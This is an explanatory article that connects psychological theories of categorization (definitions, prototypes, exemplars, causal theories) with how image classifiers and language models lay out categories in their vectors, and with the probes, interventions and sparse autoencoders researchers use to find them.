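# How robots and AI systems represent categories, and how far their categories match human ones

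## What a category is, for people and for a neural network

A category is a set of things that a person or a machine treats as the same kind, such as birds, cups or insults. People sort things into categories all day without noticing. Computers now do it too, for example when a phone groups photographs by what they show or a moderation system flags abusive messages. In most such systems, no programmer wrote rules for what counts as a bird. The system learned to sort by adjusting a very large set of numbers as it worked through examples, and researchers have to find out afterwards what those numbers do. Psychologists have long had a similar problem with people, who can recognize birds easily but struggle to say what a bird is. Much of the vocabulary that researchers now apply to machines comes from psychologists' answers to that problem.

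Noba's *Categories and Concepts*, a textbook chapter by the psychologist Gregory Murphy, distinguishes categories from concepts. The category of trucks exists in the world, while a person's concept of trucks is in their head and can be wrong about the category. The concept lets the person recognise a truck and know what to expect of it. Lupyan's *Categorization* (2026) gives the example of someone who categorises an unfamiliar object as an apple and can then infer how it will taste and that it will bruise if it falls.

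Philosophers also distinguish a category's extension, meaning its members, from its intension, meaning the rule or structure that picks them out. They often illustrate this by assuming that every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa. "Animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys" then have the same extension but different intensions, so even a complete list of members would not show which one someone had in mind. Psychologists have proposed four main accounts of what people use to pick out a category's members.

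### Definitions

The oldest account is that people use definitions to categorize things. According to Lupyan, Plato and Aristotle held that membership in a category was absolute and depended on essences or on necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary if every member meets it, and conditions are sufficient if anything that meets them all is a member. Psychologists assumed this account in their early experiments. From 1956 on, they invented categories such as "all red triangles" and measured how quickly people found the rule.

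Rules like that are easy to invent, but everyday categories rarely follow them. In his Noba chapter, Murphy recalls a dog that lost her bark with age. She no longer fit the definition "a four-legged animal that barks", but nobody doubted that she was still a dog. Ludwig Wittgenstein made the same point about games, which overlap in many ways, like the faces in a family, but have no one feature in common.

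The failure to find a definition for a category may only mean that nobody has looked hard enough. Borderline cases are stronger evidence against definitions because they bear on how people mentally represent categories. Noba describes two studies of such cases. In 1979, Hampton asked people which items belonged to which categories and found no gap between members and nonmembers. Sinks were barely included as kitchen utensils, and sponges were barely excluded. In 1978, McCloskey and Glucksberg asked people the same category questions twice, two weeks apart. On borderline items, such as whether an olive is a fruit, people changed their answer up to 22 percent of the time, which they would have little reason to do if they were working from a definition.

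### Prototypes and the basic level

People judge some members of a category to be better examples of it than others. They rate a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, and psychologists call this quality typicality. If membership only meant meeting a set of conditions, every member would be as good an example as every other. Eleanor Rosch reported in *Principles of Categorization* (1978) that people agree overwhelmingly in such ratings, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. People are also faster to confirm that something belongs to a category when it is a typical member. In 1975 Rosch and Mervis had explained differences in typicality by family resemblance. The more attributes a member shares with the rest of its category, and the fewer it shares with neighbouring categories, the more typical people judge it. Robins fly and sing, as many birds do, while penguins swim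 expertly and have wings that work like fins.

On the prototype account, a concept is a summary of this kind. It might be a list of weighted features. For birds, having feathers would carry a lot of weight, eating worms less, and living in Antarctica very little. A new item goes in the category whose summary it matches best. The classic evidence came from Posner and Keele in 1968. They showed people dot patterns that were random distortions of originals the people had not seen. After training, people classified the unseen originals more accurately than new distortions, and only slightly less accurately than the distortions they had studied. They seemed to have averaged the patterns they saw.

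However, people judge some members to be more typical than others even when a category has a definition. Lupyan notes that people rate a triangle with three equal sides as more typical than one with unequal sides. Graded ratings alone therefore cannot show that a category lacks a sharp boundary. Rosch had measured judgments, and she denied that prototypes were a theory of mental representation. Either a stored summary or a set of remembered examples could produce her ratings.

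Categories also nest. The same object can be a piece of furniture, a chair and a desk chair, and people strongly prefer to call it a chair. Rosch (1976) and her students called this middle level the basic level. When they showed people pictures and asked for the first name that came to mind, 1,595 of the names were basic-level, 14 were more specific and one was more general. The basic level is a compromise between finer categories, which let a person predict more from the name, and coarser ones, which save effort. People can list few attributes that all furniture shares, many that chairs share, and hardly any more for kitchen chairs. Where the basic level falls depends on what a person knows. The researchers had expected "oak" to be a basic-level name, but found that for their participants the basic level was "tree". Birdwatchers, however, go straight to "sparrow" rather than "bird".

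### Exemplars

Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item by recalling individual category members, or exemplars, that resemble it, rather than by consulting a summary of the category. Overall similarity is the product of the similarities on each dimension. If two objects match in colour to a degree of 0.5 and in shape to a degree of 0.2, their overall similarity is 0.1. A near-total mismatch on one dimension therefore makes overall similarity close to zero, however well the objects match on the others. This could explain why people don't classify a mannequin as a human being, even though it resembles one in many respects.

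Posner and Keele's result is consistent with this theory. An average pattern usually lies close to many of the studied patterns, so a person with no summary would classify it easily. Medin and Schaffer pointed out that almost every theory predicts good performance on prototypes, and that an experiment must be specially designed to tell the theories apart.

They built one from geometric figures that varied in colour, form, size and number, with two values for each, coded 1 and 0. Five figures belonged to category A, whose prototype was 1111, and four to category B. The figure 1110 differs from the prototype in one place and 1010 differs in two, so on the prototype account 1110 should be easier to learn. But 1110 is also one place away from two figures in B, 1100 and 0110, whereas 1010 is one place away from two figures in A and none in B. The 32 participants averaged 4.9 errors on 1110 and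 3.3 on 1010. Only 19 of them reached the target of one faultless run, but the others also made fewer errors on 1010.

Robert Nosofsky extended the theory to dimensions that vary continuously. In the version that Nosofsky set out in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* (1988), each exemplar is a point in a psychological space, and similarity falls off exponentially with distance. For a new item x and two categories with equally familiar members, the rule is:

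S(A) = the sum of exp(−c · d(x, a)) over every stored member a of A

P(A) = S(A) / (S(A) + S(B))

Here P(A) is the probability that a person puts x in A, and d is the distance between two points. The function exp(−z) equals 1 when z is 0 and shrinks towards 0 as z grows. The constant c sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and Nosofsky's formula is the case where c is 1.

The prototype and exemplar accounts can put the same item in different categories. Suppose A has members at 0 and 10 on a line, B has members at 6 and 8, and the new item is at 5. The average of A is also 5, although A has no members near that point, and the average of B is 7. The item therefore belongs to A on the prototype account. On the exemplar account with c = 1, both members of A are 5 away and each contributes exp(−5), or about 0.007, so S(A) is about 0.013. The members of B are 1 and 3 away and contribute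 about 0.368 and 0.050, so S(B) is about 0.418. The probability of B is therefore 0.418 / 0.431, or about 0.97. A smaller c lowers this probability (to about 0.58 at c = 0.1), but B remains more probable than A for every positive c.

Exemplars can also explain results that seem to require a stored prototype. In a study that Nosofsky reanalysed, people learned to assign descriptions of persons to two clubs. When tested afterwards, they were most confident in classifying the two prototypes, which they had never seen, but most confident of having seen some descriptions that had appeared often. Other psychologists had concluded that people store both the instances and something more abstract. Nosofsky closely reproduced the order of both sets of ratings using only exemplars and one adjustable number. In his model, classification depended on a description's similarity to one club relative to the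 other, while recognition depended on its total similarity to all the stored exemplars.

Exemplar models have performed best in most of the laboratory comparisons. Murphy's Noba chapter reasonably cautions that participants in these experiments usually see a few items over and over, which is rarely how people learn a category such as squirrels in everyday life.

### Theories

Prototypes and exemplars both work by similarity, and similarity depends on which features count. Birds have eyes and feet as well as wings and beaks, but people don't call something a bird because it has eyes. Wings count for more, partly because they set birds apart from other animals. Murphy and Medin gave a broader explanation in 1985, arguing that people hold rough theories of how things work and that a feature matters when it has a causal role in the theory, as wings do in explaining flight.

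Such knowledge affects how quickly people learn a category. In an experiment by Murphy and Allopenna, people learned an invented kind of building much faster when its features made sense together. They easily learned about an underwater building that divers live in and reach by submarine, but took longer to learn about a desert building that farmers reach by submarine, with polar bears as pets. A theory of concepts that only counts features or stores examples does not predict this difference.

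The best-known case, which Noba retells, is Frank Keil's from 1989. Keil described an operation in which someone dyed a raccoon black, gave it a white stripe and implanted a sac of foul-smelling stuff under its tail. He then showed people a picture of a skunk and said the animal now looked like that. They answered that it was still a raccoon. When he described a coffeepot that someone had rebuilt to look and work like a bird feeder, they agreed that it was now a bird feeder. Outward similarity cannot explain both answers, since each object ended up resembling the new kind. A defender of prototypes could add hidden features, such as having raccoon parents, and weight them heavily for animals and lightly for coffeepots, but choosing those weights requires a theory of animals and coffeepots. Murphy and Medin offered no formula like Nosofsky's, so their account is less precise and harder to test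 with numbers.

Many researchers now think people combine several of these methods, but they still disagree about how much a person's categories stay the same across contexts.

### Neural networks

An artificial neural network is a calculation arranged in steps called layers. The input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness values of a photograph's pixels. Each layer contains many units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies one simple operation, such as replacing a negative total with zero. With weights of 0.5 and −1, for instance, the inputs 4 and 1 give 2 − 1 = 1. The results from a layer's units form a list of numbers, or vector, which is the layer's representation of the photograph. The next layer takes that vector as input. In a network for classifying photographs, the last layer produces a score for each label, and the program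 reports the label with the highest score.

The weights usually start out random, so the network's first labels are no better than guesses. To train the network, the program runs labelled photographs through it, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce the error. It then changes all the weights a little in those directions and repeats this with more photographs, many thousands of times. Language models learn from text by the same method, with the next piece of text as the label. As the weights change, so does the vector that the network produces for a given photograph. Engineers choose the examples, the labels and the arrangement of layers, but they don't choose the vectors, which result from training.

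A vector of 500 numbers is also a point in a 500-dimensional space, so we can measure the distance between any two photographs and use it in Nosofsky's formula. Psychologists had mostly tested their models on simple figures with a few dimensions that the experimenter chose, but a photograph of a real bird has no such short list of dimensions. *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations* (2017) took the coordinates from a convolutional network, a network designed for images that applies the same small filters across the whole picture. An exemplar model predicted people's choices best, and several prototype models did nearly as well.

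The larger study, *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale by combining deep networks* (2019), gathered over 500,000 human judgments on 10,000 photographs from ten categories. Representations from two networks trained to classify predicted these judgments well, but hand-designed visual features did not. With the better representations, simple prototype models beat exemplar models, contrary to thirty years of laboratory results. A plausible reason is that training to classify had already drawn the members of each category together, and an average describes a tight cluster well. In both studies, the researchers themselves added the prototype or exemplar rule to the network's vectors, so the results concern human choices and don't show how a network arrives at its own labels.

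A network's label doesn't show which features the network used to choose it. Suppose that every bird in the training photographs sits on a branch, and that nothing else in them does. One network's "bird" score might rise with feathers and another's with branches. Both would label every photograph correctly, so their error would give no reason to prefer one to the other. On those photographs, their "bird" categories have the same extension but different intensions, like "animal with a heart" and "animal with kidneys". A photograph of a penguin on ice or a squirrel in a tree would separate the two networks in a way that more birds on branches would not, just as the figures 1110 and 1010 separated theories that agreed about prototypes. If a network called the penguin a bird, that would be evidence that it wasn't relying on branches, but it wouldn't show that it was relying on feathers. The score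 might depend on the beak, the outline or some mixture of features that has no name in English.

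## How a category is laid out inside a network

A network computes its "bird" score from the vector at its last layer, whatever features it uses. The vectors for bird photographs must therefore lie where a simple calculation can separate them from everything else. They could form a cluster, fill a region, lie far out in one direction or follow a curve. The shape affects which members are borderline and whether some members can be better examples than others.

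### Clusters and convex regions

In a cluster, the members of a category lie around their mean, which is the average of their vectors taken entry by entry. A new item goes in the category with the nearest mean, which makes this a geometric version of the prototype account. Suppose the bird mean is at 0 on a line and the mammal mean is at 10. An item at 4.8 is only just a bird, because the boundary is at 5. An item at −4.8 is equally atypical of birds, but it is much farther from the mammal mean. A member can therefore be a poor example of its category without being a borderline case, just as most people consider penguins atypical but clearly birds.

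Many everyday categories in language models fit this description. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2024) used the models' vectors for 1,112 items in 18 categories, such as clothing, furniture and weapons. The researchers left out one item at a time, averaged the remaining members of each category, and assigned the missing item to the category whose mean was closest in angle. The models averaged about 90 percent correct, where random guessing would give about 6 percent. But the researchers had removed items that belonged to more than one category, so the test included few of the hardest cases.

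The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed a looser condition in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). He argued that natural categories occupy convex regions of a space whose dimensions are qualities such as hue, size or sweetness. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If two shades are red, for example, every shade between them is red too. Borderline members lie near the edge of the region, and an item halfway between two clear members can't be borderline.

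Sorting by the nearest mean always produces convex regions, because the boundary between two means is flat, but sorting by remembered examples can produce regions that are not convex. In the earlier example, A had members at 0 and 10, and B had members at 6 and 8. The exemplar rule put the point 5 in B, although it lies between two members of A. Convexity therefore restricts what a category can look like, and a person or network that stores examples could violate it.

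### Directions and curved surfaces

A category can also correspond to a direction. To find how far an item lies along a direction, we multiply each of the item's numbers by the direction's matching entry and add the results, as a unit in the network does with its weights. This sum is called the dot product. With the direction (1, 0), the item (3, 7) scores 1 × 3 + 0 × 7 = 3. An image classifier computes its label scores this way, usually with a constant added.

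On this account, an item is borderline if its score is close to the threshold for membership, and no score is too high. "Tall" works like this, since nobody is too tall to count as tall, but "medium-sized" works like a cluster, since an item can be too small or too large. If "bird" is only a direction, some strange image could score higher as a bird than any real bird. If "bird" is a cluster, that image would lie past the mean and be less typical.

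Some categories are best described by a curve. *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues, 2024) describes a method, pioneered by the psychologist Roger Shepard, that places items so that the distances between them match people's similarity judgments. When Shepard applied it to colours, they formed a circle running from red through orange, yellow, green, blue and purple back to red. Turquoise is borderline because it lies between blue and green on the circle. A straight line from red to green crosses the inside of the circle, where there are no pure hues, and the average of all the hues is at the centre, so neither a mean nor a single direction describes this layout well. The paper also cites work in which similarity judgments from the language model GPT-3 produced a circle for colours and a helix for musical pitch.

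The same points can fit more than one description. If a category forms a tight cluster far from everything else, its points lie in a convex region, are closer to their own mean than to any other category's, and score highly along the direction that leads to the cluster. A result like the 90 percent above therefore shows that a category is easy to separate, but not which of these shapes it has.

### Neural collapse

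In image classifiers, long training pushes the last layer towards a particular layout. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training* (2020). They kept training networks that already labelled nearly all their training photographs correctly. Training can still reduce the error measure at that stage, because it depends on how far the correct label's score exceeds the others. Across three network designs and seven standard image collections, the last layer's representations of the photographs in each class moved closer to their class mean. The class means also spread out until they were equally far from the overall mean, with the same angle between every pair.

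The size of that angle follows from the number of classes, K. Its cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal vectors) and −1 for opposite vectors. Measure each class mean from the overall mean and scale it to length 1. The K vectors then add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. Multiplying out that square gives K terms equal to 1, one for each vector with itself, and K(K − 1) terms equal to the cosine c between two different vectors:

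K + K(K − 1)c = 0, and so c = −1/(K − 1)

With two classes, the vectors point in opposite directions, and with three they are 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes, the cosine of the angle between any two vectors is about −0.001, which is almost a right angle. No other arrangement of the same number of vectors separates every pair by at least this angle.

Complete collapse would remove typicality from the last layer. Every training photograph of a bird would be at the same point, so a robin and a penguin would both be at distance zero from the mean. Collapse would also remove similarity between classes. In a network with separate labels for robins, sparrows and trucks, robins would be as far from sparrows as from trucks.

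Real networks only approach this limit, and the result applies to training photographs. The vectors for new photographs still scatter around the class means, and earlier layers can keep differences that the last layer has lost. The classifier vectors that predicted human judgments of 10,000 photographs can't have collapsed completely, because every photograph in a class would then have received the same prediction.

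### Hierarchies

People's categories nest inside one another, but a layout with all classes equally far apart can't show which classes belong to the same larger category. Language models are trained on a different task from image classifiers, because a sentence can continue in many ways and there is no single correct answer to learn. Representing what robins share with sparrows can help a language model predict text, since many sentences could continue with either.

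A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its last layer produces a vector for the text so far, and the model also has a stored vector for every token it could write next. The dot product of the two is the token's score, and the model converts scores to probabilities:

P(token) = exp(text · token) / the sum of exp(text · other) over all tokens

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, looked for a vector that would represent "animal" in this calculation. Adding it to the text's vector should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". The logarithm of those odds is text · (dog − cat). Adding the animal vector changes it by animal · (dog − cat), which is zero only if animal · dog = animal · cat. So if a perfect animal vector exists,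 every animal word has the same dot product with it, and by this measure a cat is as much an animal as a dog is. With a suitable choice of origin, every non-animal word has a dot product of 0 with it.

The same reasoning covers subcategories. Adding the animal vector should not favour birds over mammals, so what separates a subcategory from its parent must be orthogonal to the parent. We can see this in a simplified example with three numbers per vector:

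- animal = (1, 0, 0)
- bird = (1, 1, 0)
- mammal = (1, −1/2, 0.87)
- reptile = (1, −1/2, −0.87)

Subtracting the animal vector from the bird vector leaves (0, 1, 0), which is at right angles to animal because their dot product is 0. The differences for mammal and reptile are also at right angles to animal, so each subcategory is the animal vector plus a vector at right angles to it. Bird · animal therefore equals animal · animal, which means that birds are represented as fully animals.

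Birds and mammals therefore resemble each other through the part they share. The cosine between their full vectors is 0.25, but the cosine between the parts that distinguish them is −0.5. The three subcategories are the corners of a triangle. Four would form a tetrahedron, and the general name for such a shape is a simplex. The triangle's sides are equal in this example, as in neural collapse with three classes, but Park and colleagues' theory does not require this.

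Moving a text's vector one unit along (1, 0, 0) adds 1 to the score of every word whose first entry is 1. If that entry is 1 for "robin" and "dog" and 0 for "truck", the odds of "robin" against "truck" rise by a factor of about 2.7, while the odds of "robin" against "dog" stay the same. Membership in "animal" is therefore all or nothing, as in a definition, and any differences in typicality have to lie in other directions.

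Angles depend on the choice of coordinates. Stretching the space of token vectors changes the angles between them, but it leaves all the model's probabilities the same if the text vectors undergo the opposite change. Park and colleagues chose the stretch that makes the token vectors vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening. They tested their theory on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy.

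For each category, the researchers estimated a vector from 70 percent of its words and tested it on the other 30 percent. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. The unused members scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the token vectors among the words, the unused members' scores fell to about 0. The similarity among members was therefore present in the vectors and did not come from the estimation method alone.

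Park and colleagues also calculated the effect of moving a text's vector from "plant" towards "animal". The log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.1 on average, while the log odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. But the second figure had a standard deviation of 1.2, enough to multiply or divide the odds for a typical pair of words by about three. Equal membership therefore holds much better for whole categories than for individual words. They had expected some scatter, since training is unlikely to produce a perfect animal vector.

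Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, objected that the right angles and simplices appear even where they mean nothing. They found similar shapes when they ran the same code on categories of random, unrelated objects, and again when they used token vectors from an untrained model. The vectors for joy and sadness were also roughly orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

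A model with six tokens, a to f, and six numbers per vector illustrates the objection. Whitening can give each token an axis of its own. Suppose a made-up category, "blegg", contains a, b and c, and its subcategory, "lant", contains only a. If we average the members' vectors, blegg is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Their difference is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0), and its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, as the theory predicts, even though the category means nothing. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all its token vectors orthogonal. But two random vectors with 2,048 entries, the number in Gemma-2B, typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero.

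Park replied that the right angles remain under a stricter test, which estimates parent and subcategory from separately chosen words. In the toy model, estimating blegg from b and c alone gives (0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 0, 0), and the cosine between blegg and lant − blegg falls from 0 to −0.58. The right angle had appeared only because a was in both lists. In the corresponding test on Gemma-2B, the cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

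This answers the objection about right angles. Names of mammals that were not used to estimate the animal vector still lie as far along it as they should, and the same does not hold for arbitrary groups of words. This result doesn't show that the simplex is a discovery about language, since any three points that are not in a line form a triangle. A right angle is also weak evidence unless there is a control in which it fails to appear.

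### Middle layers and longer names

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the last layer and to words that are single tokens, so it can't show how a model represents Babe Ruth as a baseball player or what happens in earlier layers. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues studied both in two Llama models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion weights.

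The researchers gave a model text such as "Osaka is part of" and took its vector for "Osaka" from a middle layer. They then fitted a linear map, a fixed table of weights plus a constant, to approximate how the model gets from this vector to the one for "Japan" in a later layer. They ran the map backwards to get a direction for "part of Japan" in the middle layer, and assigned each new place to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the place's vector. They fitted a separate map for each subject area and each level of the hierarchy. For places, they fitted the maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

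As a comparison, they also used the plain average of each parent's members as its direction. To check whether the model uses the directions, they subtracted the direction for the true parent, added the one for another, and counted how often the new parent became the more probable answer. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Subject | Correct parent, learned map | Correct parent, average of members | Successful edits, learned map |
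|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 68% | 41% | 67% |
| Research topics | 52% | 29% | 35% |
| People | 89% | 47% | 65% |
| Organizations | 93% | 35% | 57% |
| Organisms | 72% | 44% | 57% |

Hierarchy is therefore present well before the last layer, including for names that span several tokens. The large gap between the first two columns is also evidence against the simplest cluster picture. An average of members includes everything they have in common, while the learned map picks out what the model uses to name the parent. The categories here were much finer than the 18 that *On the Tip of the Tongue* separated easily, so the two results are compatible.

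Even the learned maps made many errors. Sakata and colleagues kept only cases the model had answered correctly in a multiple-choice quiz, so the model's ignorance can't explain most of them. In one error, the maps correctly placed the dolphin among the cetaceans but then placed it among the fish. This should not happen in Park's layout, because the cetacean vector would include the mammal vector. Sakata's method uses a separate map for each level, so nothing forces the levels to agree, and the mistake may lie in the maps rather than in the model.

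Even when a category can be read from a model, editing it may not change the model's answer. On a set of examples common to all four models, the maps found the correct parent for 80 percent of organisms in Qwen3 14B, but only 12 percent of the edits worked. The information the maps found occupied roughly 150 to 250 of several thousand dimensions. Places, people and organisms mostly used different dimensions but were arranged similarly within them. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) attributes such arrangements to which words appear together in text.

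A language model computes a new vector for a word each time the word appears. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) therefore describe a concept as a cloud of points, one for each context, rather than the single location assumed so far. They compared 23 models from six families by measuring how the vectors for about 1,000 words moved when they replaced a neutral prompt with one about, for example, the word's category or sensory properties.

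The words moved in different directions, and the most common direction accounted for only 7 to 15 percent of the variation. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones, though these correlations were modest (none stronger than about −0.4).

Words that moved alike in one model nevertheless tended to move alike in others. Vectors from two models can't be compared directly, because their entries have no common meaning and may differ in number, so Hu and colleagues compared the relations between words' movements instead. To predict how a word would move in one model, they averaged the movements of other words in that model, giving more weight to those that had moved more like it in a different model. These predictions were significantly better than chance.

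Better models also agreed more closely with the strongest one, Qwen2.5-32B. On one measure, agreement correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and at only 0.31 with model size. On another measure, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.67. The researchers could not separate a model's ability from the quality of its training data, so better models may agree simply because they learned from similar text.

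### Whether a vector can be a concept

Piantadosi and colleagues argue that vectors can, at least in principle, do everything concepts do, in people as well as machines. This is a much stronger claim than that vectors contain information about a category. Distance between vectors can represent typicality, with "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Subtraction can represent some relations, since the difference between the vectors for "car" and "cars" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "apple" and "apples".

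But nearness alone can't capture a definition. The number 1,001 is very close to 1,000, but only 1,000 is even. As with triangles, people find some even numbers more typical than others but can still apply the definition. This is a serious objection to representing categories as clusters, but a much weaker one to using vectors at all, because a vector could have one entry that is 1 for every even number and 0 for every odd one, while its other entries vary with size or familiarity. Park and colleagues' animal vector works in much the same way, since all animals count equally as members along one direction and can vary along the others.

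Piantadosi and colleagues argue instead that people produce definitions from their concepts, which are not themselves made of definitions. They cite systems that turn a word's vector into a definition, and others that find the word from its definition. This view fits the case of the dog who was still a dog after she lost her bark. However, a system that can state a definition may still sort things in some other way, so these results do not show how it decides what belongs in a category.

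Causal theories are harder to represent. Classifying by distance based on appearance would label Frank Keil's raccoon, which was altered to look like a skunk, as a skunk. But a vector can also encode other facts, such as what an animal's parents were, through an operation called binding. If "parents" is the vector (1, −1, 1, −1) and "raccoon" is (1, 1, −1, −1), multiplying them entry by entry gives (1, −1, −1, 1), which stands for "the parents are raccoons". Multiplying that by "parents" again gives back (1, 1, −1, −1), or "raccoon". With thousands of entries, one can add a second pair for "looks like a skunk" to the same vector and still recover either fact, with a little noise.

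So one vector can record both the animal's parentage and its appearance. But the vector, like prototypes with hidden features, lacks a rule for which of them matters. That rule has to be in the calculation that uses the vector. Piantadosi and colleagues accept this, and say that vectors get their meaning from their role in such calculations. They compare this to a computer that stores a fraction as a pair of whole numbers. In the pair (2, 3), 2 is the numerator only because of how the program adds and multiplies pairs.

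This reply meets the objection, but it makes the view that concepts are vectors hard to disprove with any fact about human concepts, because vectors with suitable operations can encode logic, family trees and whole computer programs. The view therefore explains little about how people think until someone specifies the operations. The case was weaker on that point, and Piantadosi and colleagues counted causal reasoning among the things that the best language models of 2024 still struggled with.

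They also point out that two of the operations they rely on conflict. Binding works best with random, nearly orthogonal vectors, but judging similarity requires related concepts to have similar vectors. They suggest that the mind might keep one shared vector for each concept and transform it differently for each task, though they leave open how to build such a system.

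## How researchers find categories in a model, and how the tools can mislead

Researchers mostly use three tools to find categories such as "animal" in a network, because nobody can spot them by reading through its vectors. With a linear probe, researchers test for a category they chose in advance. With an intervention, they change a vector and measure the effect on the model's answers. With a sparse autoencoder, they search a large collection of vectors without using labels. All three tools can suggest a category that the model doesn't have, or miss one that it does.

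### Linear probes

To build a probe for "animal", a researcher runs many words through a model, some of them names of animals, and saves each word's vector x at one layer. The probe multiplies the entries by weights w, adds a constant b and turns the total into a probability:

P(animal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels, but doesn't change the model. The researcher then tests the probe on new words. The weights w also form a direction in the space, which shows where the category might lie.

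In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a word's first letter from vectors inside Gemma 2 2B, a successor to the model that Park and colleagues studied. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:" and took the vector at "dog". First letters make a good test because there are no borderline cases and the right answer is always known.

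An accurate probe shows that the vectors contain enough information to distinguish the category, but not that the model uses that information. For example, a layer might have one unit that is 1 for animals and 0 for everything else, with every weight leading out of that unit set to zero. A probe on this layer would identify animals perfectly, but deleting the unit wouldn't change what the model does. A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies the category, such as branches in bird photographs.

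Between 2016 and 2019, researchers used probes to find many kinds of information in language models' vectors, including parts of speech and sentence length. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount this history in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and warn that deciding what the presence of information shows takes care. In Qwen3 14B, for example, Sakata and colleagues could use their maps to read the categories of most organisms, but few of their edits changed the model's answer.

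### Interventions

Such edits are called interventions. To remove a direction of length 1 from a vector, researchers take the dot product of the two and subtract that multiple of the direction from the vector. For example, removing (1, 0) from (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). To strengthen a property, they add a multiple of its direction. The model then runs its remaining layers on the altered vector, and the researchers compare the new output with the original.

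In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions from pairs of opposites. For one direction, they subtracted the vector for "ugly" from the vector for "beautiful", did the same for nine similar pairs, and averaged the ten differences. They scaled the result to a third of the length of a middle-layer vector for a word such as "piano" and added it to that vector. They then asked the model whether it associated the word more with, for example, "soft" or "hard". They changed only the vectors at the word itself, so the edit could affect the answer only through how the model represented that word.

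Pushing a word along one of their 32 directions also changed the model's answers about the others, and these side effects were larger for directions that were closer together. Geometry explains this, because if two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, a step of 1 along the first is also a step of 0.5 along the second. So when an intervention works, the answer may have changed because the researcher also moved the word along a neighbouring category's direction. For example, adding an "animal" direction to "truck" might make the model more likely to write that trucks breathe, but this could be because "truck" also moved along a "living thing" direction.

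A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because the model may have the information somewhere else. Chanin and colleagues could not use this method after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model had copied the first letter from the word to the end of the prompt, so changing the word's vector had little effect.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and interventions on chosen directions can only test categories that a researcher has thought of. Other categories are hard to find by examining one unit at a time, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features' directions overlap.

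A vector with two entries can hold only two features if their directions must be at right angles. But it can hold three at 120 degrees to one another: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the vector's dot product with that feature's direction is 1, and its dot products with the other two are −0.5. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero removes those two errors. If the first two features are present together, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1, so this works best when features rarely occur together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, far more directions fit at nearly right angles than at exact right angles, and any one sentence involves only a small share of the features a model can represent.

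A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this packing. It is a small network with one middle layer, which usually has many more units than the vector has entries. Researchers call these units latents. The autoencoder takes in a vector x, computes the latents f, and uses them to build a copy x̂ of the vector:

f = ReLU(E · x + b)

x̂ = D · f + c

E and D are tables of weights, called the encoder and the decoder, b and c are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each latent has its own direction in the decoder, and x̂ is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by how active its latent is, plus c. Training lowers the loss:

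loss = |x − x̂|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows when many latents are active at once, and λ sets its weight. Some designs, called TopK, instead keep only the k most active latents for each input. After training, researchers read the texts on which a latent is most active and give it a name such as "starts with S".

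### Splitting

The researcher chooses how many latents the autoencoder has, and that number affects which categories appear. In one autoencoder with about 16,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found two for words that begin with L, one for capital L and one for lower case. This kind of splitting does little harm if the researcher finds both latents, but it means that two latents don't necessarily correspond to two categories in the model.

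In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of size by training eight autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI. They then moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. A latent that lowered the reconstruction error added something the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that raised the error mostly repeated what was already there. The smallest autoencoder had missed some features. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest, 657 had no close match in the smallest, including one for the phrase "make sure".

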